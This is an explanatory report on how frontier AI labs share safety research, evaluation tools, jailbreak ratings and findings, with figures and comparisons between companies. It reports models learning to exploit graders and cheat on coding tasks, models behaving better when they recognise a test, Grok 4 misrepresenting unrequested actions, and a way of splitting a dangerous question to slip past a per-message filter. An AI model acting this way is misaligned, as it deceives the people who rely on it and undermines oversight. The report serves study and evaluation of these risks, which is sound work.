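Apollo came up with the research direction, led most of the work and did much of the writing. Jenny Nitishinskaya led OpenAI's side and carried out most of the training. Redwood Research contributed two models with public weights that it had trained to cheat on coding tasks, which gave Højmark and colleagues an independent check on their method. In one test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on the Chinese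 model Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that the gpt-oss model seemed to have absorbed the training more deeply.

Outsiders could have done this part of the study without anyone's permission. Ordinary access is also enough for many comparisons between companies' models. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 dilemmas, and found that the models often responded very differently.

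But outsiders could not have shown that the tendency grew during a commercial lab's own training, because only OpenAI had the intermediate versions of o3, and companies almost never release such versions. Working with one lab also limited the paper. For Anthropic's models, Højmark and colleagues had to cite the company's own published findings, for example that a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes. Until Anthropic or Google runs the same experiment on its own training, nobody can compare the labs on this point.

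Apollo is not fully independent either. It needs OpenAI's cooperation for this kind of work, and it has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped create. OpenAI did let Apollo publish an unflattering result, which counts in the arrangement's favour, but readers cannot know whether other results stayed private.

### A theory with authors at two rival labs

On 3 December 2026, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo and Redwood published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with the same amount of computing, training on a wider variety of tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as working out what the grader rewards.

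As a simplified example, suppose a model gets 1,000 rewarded attempts. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded 1,000 times, as often as a general habit of pleasing the grader. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can be rewarded at most 10 times, while the general habit can still be rewarded all 1,000 times.

An earlier and simpler model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Even when the habit of thinking about reward was very rare at the start, enough variety in the training tasks could make it dominant by the end. The boundary between the habit becoming dominant and failing to do so was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the habit's initial frequency can be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor.

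If the prediction is right, it is awkward for every lab, because varied training also helps make a model useful for many kinds of work. A theory like this exposes less than an experiment does, which may have made it easier for employees of two competitors to write one together. Outside researchers can test the prediction on small models with public weights. To test it at the scale of a commercial model, a lab would have to train two versions with equal computing power and different mixtures of tasks, then share the results.

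## Shared software, benchmarks and open models

After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI concluded that shared testing software would make later rounds easier. Several organisations now give away such software, along with benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) and models with public weights, to try to fix a long-standing lack of comparable safety results. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues noted in *HELM Safety* (2024) that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Each developer mostly reported results from its own narrow selection of benchmarks, so readers could seldom compare two companies on the same test.

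Companies can share a tool to three degrees. One company can publish it for anyone to use, rivals can use it in their own work, or rivals can govern it together, so that no single company decides what the next version measures. These steps need not happen in order. Some tools end up with a government body or a non-profit, which takes control away from the original company without giving it to competitors.

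### Inspect

Inspect is free software for running evaluations, which AISI released in May 2024. The documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, explains it with a small test of whether a model can keep track of what other people know. The test has four parts:

1. The dataset is a table of questions and correct answers. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the answer is "pantry". (For Noah, it would be "bucket".)
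2. The solver is the series of steps that the model goes through. Here Inspect asks it to reason step by step, collects an answer, then asks it to criticise and improve that answer.
3. The scorer marks the result. Models often reply in long sentences, so a second model judges whether the reply agrees with the correct answer.
4. The log is a file that records the run, and a viewer lets researchers go through it question by question.

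Inspect works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, among others, and with models the tester has downloaded. A tester can run the same test on a competitor's model by changing the model's name in one command.

Apollo Research replaced its own testing software with Inspect after a three-month trial. It wanted features that would have taken months to build, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the company said it expected to benefit more if others switched too. METR contributes code to Inspect and has built its testing platform on it.

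There is less evidence about the frontier labs. In late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that Inspect's contributors, then just over 50, included frontier labs, but it did not name any. The number of contributors has since passed 240. Anthropic has clearly adopted Inspect, since its auditing tool, Petri, runs on it.

Free software takes time to maintain. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now runs Inspect's companion library of more than 200 ready-made tests. According to the notice in *Inspect Evals*, the library now accepts code changes only from contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the logs that demonstrate it.

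### Petri

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to find faults that emerge over a longer conversation, which a fixed list of questions cannot catch. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, for example one in which the target model finds private information that could clear somebody of blame. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the responses of any software the target tries to use. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse.

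The first version had 111 scenarios. Anthropic's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored slightly better than GPT-5, and Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional". The next version partly addressed the concern that Anthropic's test might favor its own model by also using other companies' models to run and score the tests. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), one Claude model and one GPT model each ran all 181 scenarios on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it.

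xAI, the maker of Grok, adopted the tool anyway. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published that April, the company reported an alignment audit with an internal tool that it had developed from Petri 2.0, using scenarios its own staff wrote. This is strong evidence of adoption, since xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and had little reason to flatter Anthropic. It may not have lasted. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has tests of honesty and sycophancy but no alignment audit. A company that adopts a rival's tool can stop using it without explaining why.

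In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, which is separate from the Meridian Institute, the organisation that ran the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. The transfer makes it harder for Anthropic to bias future versions, but it didn't give rivals a formal say in Petri's development, and Meridian Labs inherited the scenarios and the list of traits that Anthropic's researchers had chosen.

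### Gemma Scope and gpt-oss-safeguard

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 2 models. The tools require access to a model's weights, which are public for Gemma 2. At each layer, the smallest Gemma 2 model represents a fragment of text as 2,304 numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite those numbers as a combination of 16,384 or more features, only a small fraction of which are active at once. Many features match something a person can name, such as legal language. Researchers can suppress a feature and see how the model's answer changes.

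Training these networks took about 15% as much computation as training the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which is far more than most universities can afford. In May 2025, participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, a competitor, helped release software for tracing the steps of a model's computation. The software supported Gemma 2, among other models, using components from Gemma Scope. An autoencoder fits only the model it was trained on, so Google DeepMind had to repeat the work for Gemma 3, and released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

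OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, checks content against written rules. Most content filters are trained to apply one fixed set of rules using thousands of labelled examples. With this model, the operator supplies the rules along with each message, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks them. A gaming forum could ban posts about cheating and narrow the ban the same day without retraining the model. However, reasoning takes time and computing power, and a filter trained on enough good examples can still be more accurate.

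OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST, a non-profit that develops free online safety tools and whose backers include OpenAI and Google. ROOST runs a community where users of such models compare results. The early testers included the chat platform Discord, a potential customer rather than a rival lab. OpenAI has published the model, but there is no good evidence that another frontier lab has adopted it. Labs that already train private filters for their own rules would have little need for it.

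### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for tests of computing speed, comes closer to joint governance. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to thousands of prompts on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm. A working group with members from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several universities designed it. MLCommons publishes a sample of prompts for practice but keeps the official ones secret, because a developer who had them could train a model to pass.

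A newer AILuminate benchmark tests whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks. MLCommons described version 0.5 as a draft for checking the method. It promised better comparability in version 1.0, which it aimed to have ready in the first quarter of 2026. In February 2026 the benchmark was at version 0.7, and MLCommons was still inviting outsiders to join its working groups (MLCommons, 2026).

AILuminate is jointly governed, but labs don't routinely report results from it. It doesn't appear in xAI's Grok 4.20 card or in the safety scorecard of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Both companies report scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which neither governs. Meta also runs Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness (how well a model understands its own circumstances). Labs seem to choose tests that are hard, well known and easy to run, regardless of who controls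 them.

### A common rating for jailbreaks

The FMF's newest shared tool is a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The FMF released version 1.0 in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the best-known rating system for ordinary software flaws.

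According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score jailbreaks in four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to describe an attack that is already in textbooks. Another, which anyone can use by pasting in a paragraph, gets the model to write working code against software that nobody has patched. Both succeed, but the second should score much higher on capability gain and ease of deployment, so a security team would know to fix it first.

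Anthropic proposed an industry scale for jailbreak severity on 30 June 2026, when it brought back its model Fable 5 after an export-control suspension, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Less than five months later, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had issued its own version, with statements of support from named staff at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, the FMF's sixth member, supplied no statement. Anyone can send comments until 21 December 2026, but the FMF will review them with its member companies, which will still decide the final version.

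It isn't yet clear whether the ratings work. The FMF still plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether a higher rating means more risk. Until it has those results, two labs could follow the framework and still disagree about which jailbreak is worse.

| Tool | Licence | Who maintains it | How far rivals share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT | AISI and Meridian Labs | Adopted by Anthropic |
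| Petri | MIT | Meridian Labs | Adopted by xAI in April 2026 |
| Gemma Scope | CC BY 4.0 | Google DeepMind | Some use in Anthropic's fellowship programme |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI, with a user community at ROOST | Published |
| AILuminate | CC BY 4.0 for sample prompts, official prompts private | MLCommons | Jointly governed, with little sign of adoption in labs' reports |
| Jailbreak rating framework | Public document | FMF | Jointly governed, too new to show adoption |

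The MIT and Apache licences let a competitor change the software and sell it. CC BY 4.0 also allows commercial use, as long as the user gives credit.

### Why the same tool can give different scores

Companies can use the same testing tool and still get results that aren't comparable. A tutorial by VIPS, a college, uses Inspect to ask a model for the capital of France and checks the reply for a match with "Paris". By default, Inspect's matching rule looks at the end of the reply, so "The capital of France is Paris" passes but "Paris is the capital of France" fails. A lab that tells its model to answer in one word can therefore score higher than a lab that doesn't, even if the two models have the same knowledge.

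Safety tests leave more room for such differences. Suppose two labs use the same 100 harmful requests on the same model, and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer. One lab tries each request once. The other tries each request ten times and counts a failure if any attempt gets a harmful answer, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Results also depend on access. If the product sold to customers has a filter that always stops 80 of the 100 requests, a lab testing the product would be expected to find fewer failures than a lab testing the model without the filter.

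| Expected harmful answers out of 100 requests | One attempt each | Ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the filter | 5 | 40 |
| Product with the filter | 1 | 8 |

All four numbers are correct, and a press release could truthfully quote any of them.

Published reports have gaps of this size. AgentHarm is a benchmark that asks AI agents to carry out plainly malicious tasks, such as fraud. xAI ran it without jailbreaks and reported that Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the requests. Meta reported 3.4% for Muse Spark 1.1, but it used only a verified subset of the tasks and judged the answers by its own content policy. The two reports don't give enough information to work out how much of the gap is real. Some of it probably is, since other companies' models also scored differently from each other on Meta's version, with 20.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

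Refusals cause similar problems in tests of dangerous knowledge. If a model refuses 40 of 100 virology questions and gets 36 of the others right, it scores 36% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if the tester excludes the refused questions. Meta excludes them, and it leaves Claude out of many of its biology comparisons because Claude refused too many questions for its score to be usable.

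An agent's test result also depends on its harness, the software that lets a model use files and tools. In a long coding test in xAI's Grok 4.6 card, each model ran in its maker's harness. That is a reasonable way to compare products, but a model could get the best score because of its harness.

Scores can also shift when the tool improves. Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri 2.0 more realistic because models that recognise a test may behave better than usual. On Claude models, the changes cut signs of this recognition by a median of 47%. They also lowered several models' scores for taking drastic action unprompted, apparently because the models no longer noticed the opportunities to misbehave. A lower score from the new version therefore does not prove that a model is safer. Anthropic warns that absolute scores mean little in any case, because they depend on the "largely arbitrary" number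 of scenarios that could provoke the behaviour.

Shared tools make comparison easier when one tester runs every model under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, launched an index of this kind on 1 December 2026, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, and measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan, a security company, writes its own benchmarks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and runs them on each new release. Its attacks drew help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. Because the same company tested both models, the difference between them is more informative than the gap between Meta's and xAI's figures.

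Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. Meta (2026) provides some support for the worry about public tests. It found evidence that recognising a test had changed how an earlier Muse Spark model behaved in 3 of 20 evaluations, mostly external tests with publicly available materials.

### Whose idea of what to measure

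Whoever writes a free test also decides what counts as a fault, and a busy safety team at another company may accept that decision. In its model card for Grok 4.20, xAI voluntarily uses a sycophancy test from Anthropic and a manipulation test from OpenAI, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a code word. But labs that all borrow tests from the same few sources can miss the same faults, as with the AI Safety Fund's biology tests.

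Gemma Scope shows how this can affect research as well as testing. It made sparse autoencoders the cheapest way for a university group to start work on interpretability. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving them lower priority, after a simpler method did better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Outside researchers who had built projects on the free autoencoders could not change direction as easily.

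The objection is weaker against tools that leave the content to the user. Inspect will run any question, gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever rules the operator writes, and Petri accepts new scenarios. xAI wrote its own scenarios, but the audit results in its Grok 4.20 card have no separate line for deceiving users, the trait for which Grok 4 had stood out in Anthropic's tests. xAI did test honesty with a modified version of MASK, a public benchmark, and reported that the rate of dishonest answers had fallen from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. Readers still can't tell whether Grok 4.20 would have done better than Grok 4 in Anthropic's scenarios.

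Labs can compare results only if they keep a tool's standard tests, which means accepting someone else's idea of what matters. They could avoid much of this trade-off by running a common set of tests unchanged and adding their own. Joint governance would matter most for the common set, because rivals would have to agree on which faults everyone reports, including those that make their own models look bad.

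## What companies keep to themselves

Even if rivals agreed on a common set of tests, each would still decide how much to publish about the results. In its report on the 2025 exchange with OpenAI, Anthropic acknowledged that developers do much of their evaluation work internally and publish it after a long delay or not at all. Developers are at least as guarded about the models they test, their training data and failed experiments.

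Companies withhold material for commercial reasons when a rival could copy it, and for security reasons when a thief or attacker could use it against their systems. They cite an information hazard when a finding could help someone cause harm. They also have legal reasons. They fear that a document will turn up in a lawsuit, and their lawyers are wary of some exchanges with rivals because of competition law.

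| What companies withhold | Main reasons | What outsiders cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Commercial, security | Study the model's internal workings, or retrain a copy to test a theory |
| Training data and methods | Commercial, legal | Trace a behaviour to its cause, or check whether the model has already seen the test questions |
| Full reasoning text | Commercial | Check how easily a monitor could catch misbehaviour |
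| Details of safeguards | Security | Work out why a safeguard failed |
| Failed experiments | Mostly commercial, though companies seldom state a reason | Avoid the same dead end, or judge how selective the published results are |
| Internal evaluations | Information hazard, commercial, legal | Repeat the test, or run it on another company's model |

A company that published its best model's weights would give away its product and let anyone remove the safeguards. Outsiders who lack that access can partly make up for it by studying models with public weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open. It puts open models roughly four months behind. That delay is tolerable for much interpretability research, but studying open models doesn't help researchers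 find out why a particular company's closed model misbehaves.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data either. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites copyright lawsuits as a reason companies don't disclose their data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. None of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their test questions. If a test and its answers were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization instead of skill.

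Companies that hide the full chain of thought mainly want to stop rivals from training on it. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published an issue brief on such "adversarial distillation" in February 2026.

Failed experiments are the easiest of these to overlook. Anthropic published *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, but that failure was good news because it meant current models could not reason about malicious tasks without a monitor noticing. A lab has less reason to announce that its new safeguard doesn't work. If a lab tries 20 useless safeguards, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one will look effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only that one result can't know about the other 19.

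Companies often publish the results of their internal evaluations but not the tests themselves. Twelve of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. No company made it possible to repeat its tests of its model's safeguards. Some of this secrecy keeps the tests out of training data, and some of it protects the public. Companies may also withhold discoveries made with a model to protect the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 with their methods for finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

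### How open the labs are

The transparency index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has disclosed the computing power used to train its flagship model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The last two averages are hard to compare because only nine questions stayed the same, many became stricter, and the index added new companies. Seven companies prepared their own reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before. The researchers had to gather Anthropic's answers themselves, and Microsoft declined to take part.

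Still, part of the fall is real. Wan and colleagues found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Anthropic five and Amazon two.

The scores by topic are more informative about safety research than the averages. The table gives the share of available points that six companies earned for the flagship models they had in mid-2025.

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Amazon | Meta | xAI |
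|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Computing power and energy | 0% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Risks and tests for them | 60% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly open about risks but disclosed almost nothing about how they built their models. Meta, which published its model's weights, disclosed more about training than about safeguards. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall for openness, so a company can be open despite lawsuits and competition. But IBM estimated that its model had cost about $10 million to build, and a company far from the frontier has fewer secrets that competitors would want.

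A newer assessment puts the companies in a similar order. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded nine companies on information sharing in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. The other five, including xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or D−.

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a company tightening its publication rules. The Financial Times reported the change in April 2025. Its story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and say that researchers often had to convince several colleagues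 that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company today releasing its papers on the transformer, the design on which nearly every current language model depends.

A company could adopt such rules for capability research and still publish its safety research freely. But the Financial Times's sources also said that DeepMind had held back research showing Google's own models performing worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A safety comparison between companies consists of these two kinds of findings.

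DeepMind's secrecy may also have driven staff away. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the talent-data firm Zeki showing that, of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research, though this is only a correlation, and rivals were also offering a great deal of money. If they are right, an embargo is partly self-defeating, because researchers who join a rival take with them much of what their unpublished papers contain.

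Anthropic has also made some of its safety work public. In a pilot exercise, it published a full written argument about the risk that its current models would act against their developers' intentions, and it knew of no such document from another frontier developer. In 2026 it published a report on unintended actions it had seen Claude take during evaluations and internal use. Outsiders could not have discovered most of the cases from internal use by testing the product.

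### Telling rivals but not the public

The FMF has tried to find a middle way between publishing a danger and staying silent about it. On 28 March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange certain information in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what the agreement covers:

- Vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison a model's training data.
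- Threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control.

Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all concerned with safety and security. For example, a company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival may generate practice examples and train its own model to resist it, but may not use the information to improve its product in other ways. That limit is easier to respect for a jailbreak than for a dangerous capability. A lab that learns that a competitor's unreleased model is unusually good at cyberattacks also learns something about how good the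 competitor's next coding product will be, and its managers can't forget this when they plan their own.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* declared the first year a success. It reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the FMF had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions that could help either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. The May brief added that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

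The FMF has published no figures to support either statement, such as how many vulnerabilities members shared, how many of the six companies contributed, or how often a warning led to a fix. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the companies use the channel often or hardly at all. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that members had exchanged, say, 40 jailbreaks and fixed 31 of them within a month. The FMF could even sort such a total by severity, using the jailbreak rating scale it released in November.

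The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) warns that companies will stop sharing information if they fear that doing so will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report serious incidents to a government. This is sensible for near misses, which companies might otherwise not write down. But these fears don't explain the lack of totals, because a total for all six members wouldn't identify any of them. The FMF's director told Congress in June that powerful AI would require trusted channels for passing information from industry to the wider public (Meserole, 2026). The FMF could start by publishing annual totals, which would take little effort.

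The agreement also leaves out non-members. xAI and the Chinese labs would not receive a warning about a jailbreak that works on their models too. The FMF planned in February to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, 2025) argues that many independent researchers either never report the flaws they find, because they lack legal protection, or report a flaw to only one developer when it affects several. The paper proposes a central office to pass each report to every company concerned. The FMF could do part of that job, but only for its six members.

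### Three tiers for biological tests

Neither full publication nor silence works well for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Other scientists need details to judge whether a test is any good, but some of those details would interest an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, recommends dividing the information by audience.

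| Audience | What a developer should share |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general method, models tested, main results and limitations |
| Trusted experts, including other developers and government agencies | The full account of the attack that the developer fears, detailed methods, and what testers did to bring out the model's abilities |
| Only those who must act on it, such as the developer or a security agency | Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets |

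A lab that tested a model on virus experiments would publish the model's score, the score of human experts, and one sample question with the name of the virus removed. If the lab found a prompt that reliably produced dangerous instructions, it would tell only the people who could fix the problem. It could tell more people once it had fixed the flaw, or after a set time such as 12 months, when newer models will often have replaced the flawed one.

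Many of these recommendations depend on the test results. If a test reveals a serious weakness in a model, even the model's name may have to stay out of the public report. This precaution is reasonable, but it means the public gets the fullest reports on models that look safe. Some experts quoted by the Frontier Model Forum want more openness whenever a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Details of the tests behind such a claim give an attacker little help, and outsiders need them to check the claim.

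The tiers also serve both public safety and private interests. The FMF recommends keeping specialised training data secret because it could be misused, publicity might give attackers ideas, and the data is proprietary. When a company withholds this data, readers can't tell which of these reasons mattered.

Later reports suggest that labs follow the tiers more readily when this means withholding information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports and found that all of them were weak on sample test material and on detailed lists of the conditions under which testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities. The FMF recommends publishing a harmless sample question but sharing the conditions only with trusted experts, so only the second gap was consistent with its guidance. Many experts wanted developers to publish the conditions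 as well, but the FMF didn't find enough agreement to recommend it.

### Two hard cases for a simple rule

The obvious rule for a responsible company is to share safety work and keep capability work to itself. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* described a similar policy in 2023. The company generally didn't publish research that makes models better at every kind of task, because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

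A lab that builds a much better filter for blocking requests about weapons is plainly doing safety work, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), frontier developers have committed to sharing such measures. But a full description of the filter would help attackers. Someone who knows that it examines each message separately, for instance, can spread a dangerous question over ten harmless-looking ones.

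Keeping the filter secret also has a drawback, because attackers can switch to another company's less protected model. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, reported what it would cost to break four leading models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use.

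Suppose an attack on the best-protected model costs $50,000 and an attack on the weakest costs $300. The leading lab shares the design of its protections with the other lab, some details leak, and the first cost falls to $20,000 while the second rises to $10,000. The leader's model is now less secure, but an attacker who would be satisfied with either model has to spend $10,000 instead of $300. Sharing in confidence therefore makes sense as long as the models are about equally useful to the attacker. A lab could use the FMF's channel to share such a design with Google, which is a member, but not with xAI.

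The public needs only evidence of how well a filter works, not its design. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on shared tests for each type of biological risk, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. So a lab can follow the rule for a filter if it treats the design, the weak points and the performance figures separately.

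A training method that makes a model both safer and more useful is harder to share, because the same technique produces both effects and they can't be separated. Learning from human preferences was such a method, and rivals published it together before anyone knew how much it would improve their products. Interpretability research can also improve both safety and usefulness. In 2023, Stanford researchers presented Hyena, a design meant to compete with the transformer while using far less computation, and wrote that progress in interpretability had made the work possible.

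If companies apply the rule strictly to methods like these, the ones that would spread fastest are the most likely to stay secret. Rivals will gladly adopt a safety technique that also improves their products, but its inventor has the strongest commercial reason to call it capability work and keep it. Each company decides which label applies to its own work. A company can easily give away a technique that makes models safer but slower, but will struggle to persuade anyone to use it.

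One compromise is to delay publication. A six-month embargo like DeepMind's lets the inventor keep its lead for about as long as it matters commercially, and everyone else gets the method afterwards. That seems fair for a method that merely makes a chatbot more polite. But if the method prevents a model from sabotaging its developers, several rivals could train and release models without it in those six months. A company that takes severe risks seriously should share such a method early and accept the commercial loss. Nobody can currently force it to, and outsiders might never learn that it had a method to share.

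### Good and bad reasons for silence

Secrecy is easiest to defend when disclosure can't be undone, as with stolen model weights or a published recipe for a jailbreak. Confidentiality can also lead companies to share more overall, since a lab may tell five competitors about a weakness that it would never make public. And a lab that gives away every advantage may lose the customers whose money pays for its safety team.

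Outsiders have to take the quality of secret work on trust. In early 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development in a dangerous way. METR, an outside evaluator, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Claude Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests. The conclusion therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company used to help argue that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers.

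The judgment of 16 employees about their own company's product is weak evidence for such an important conclusion, though they may well have been right, since they used the model every day. METR could point out this weakness only because it knew what the conclusion was based on. If Anthropic had published only the words "very low risk", it would have looked more convincing. Similarly, OpenAI got bad headlines later in the year for reporting that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. Companies that disclose little can avoid this sort of criticism, which gives the others a reason to disclose less.

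Security and information hazards don't justify hiding the number of people in a survey, the failure rate of a filter on a standard test, or the number of warnings that rivals exchanged, because such figures reveal little to an attacker and can't easily be copied into a product. Publishing them mostly exposes a company to embarrassment. Several recent American state laws require AI companies to describe their safety practices in public, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but a company can do this at length without revealing how well those practices work.

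## Competition law and joint research

Companies also keep safety findings from their rivals because their lawyers worry about competition law (antitrust law in the US). The law doesn't forbid competitors from doing research together, and in 1984 the US Congress passed an act to encourage such research. But the act has gaps, and people disagree about how much the remaining legal risk deters AI companies from cooperating.

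### Which agreements are illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade", but not decisions that companies make independently. If Anthropic delays a model, and OpenAI reads the news and decides to do the same, neither has broken this rule, but they may well have if their managers arranged the two delays over the phone.

Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts don't treat all agreements alike. Some kinds are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less usually fall under this rule, whatever the motive. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. If two labs build a test together and their products become more reliable, that counts in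 the project's favour, but it counts against the project if they also stop competing on reliability.

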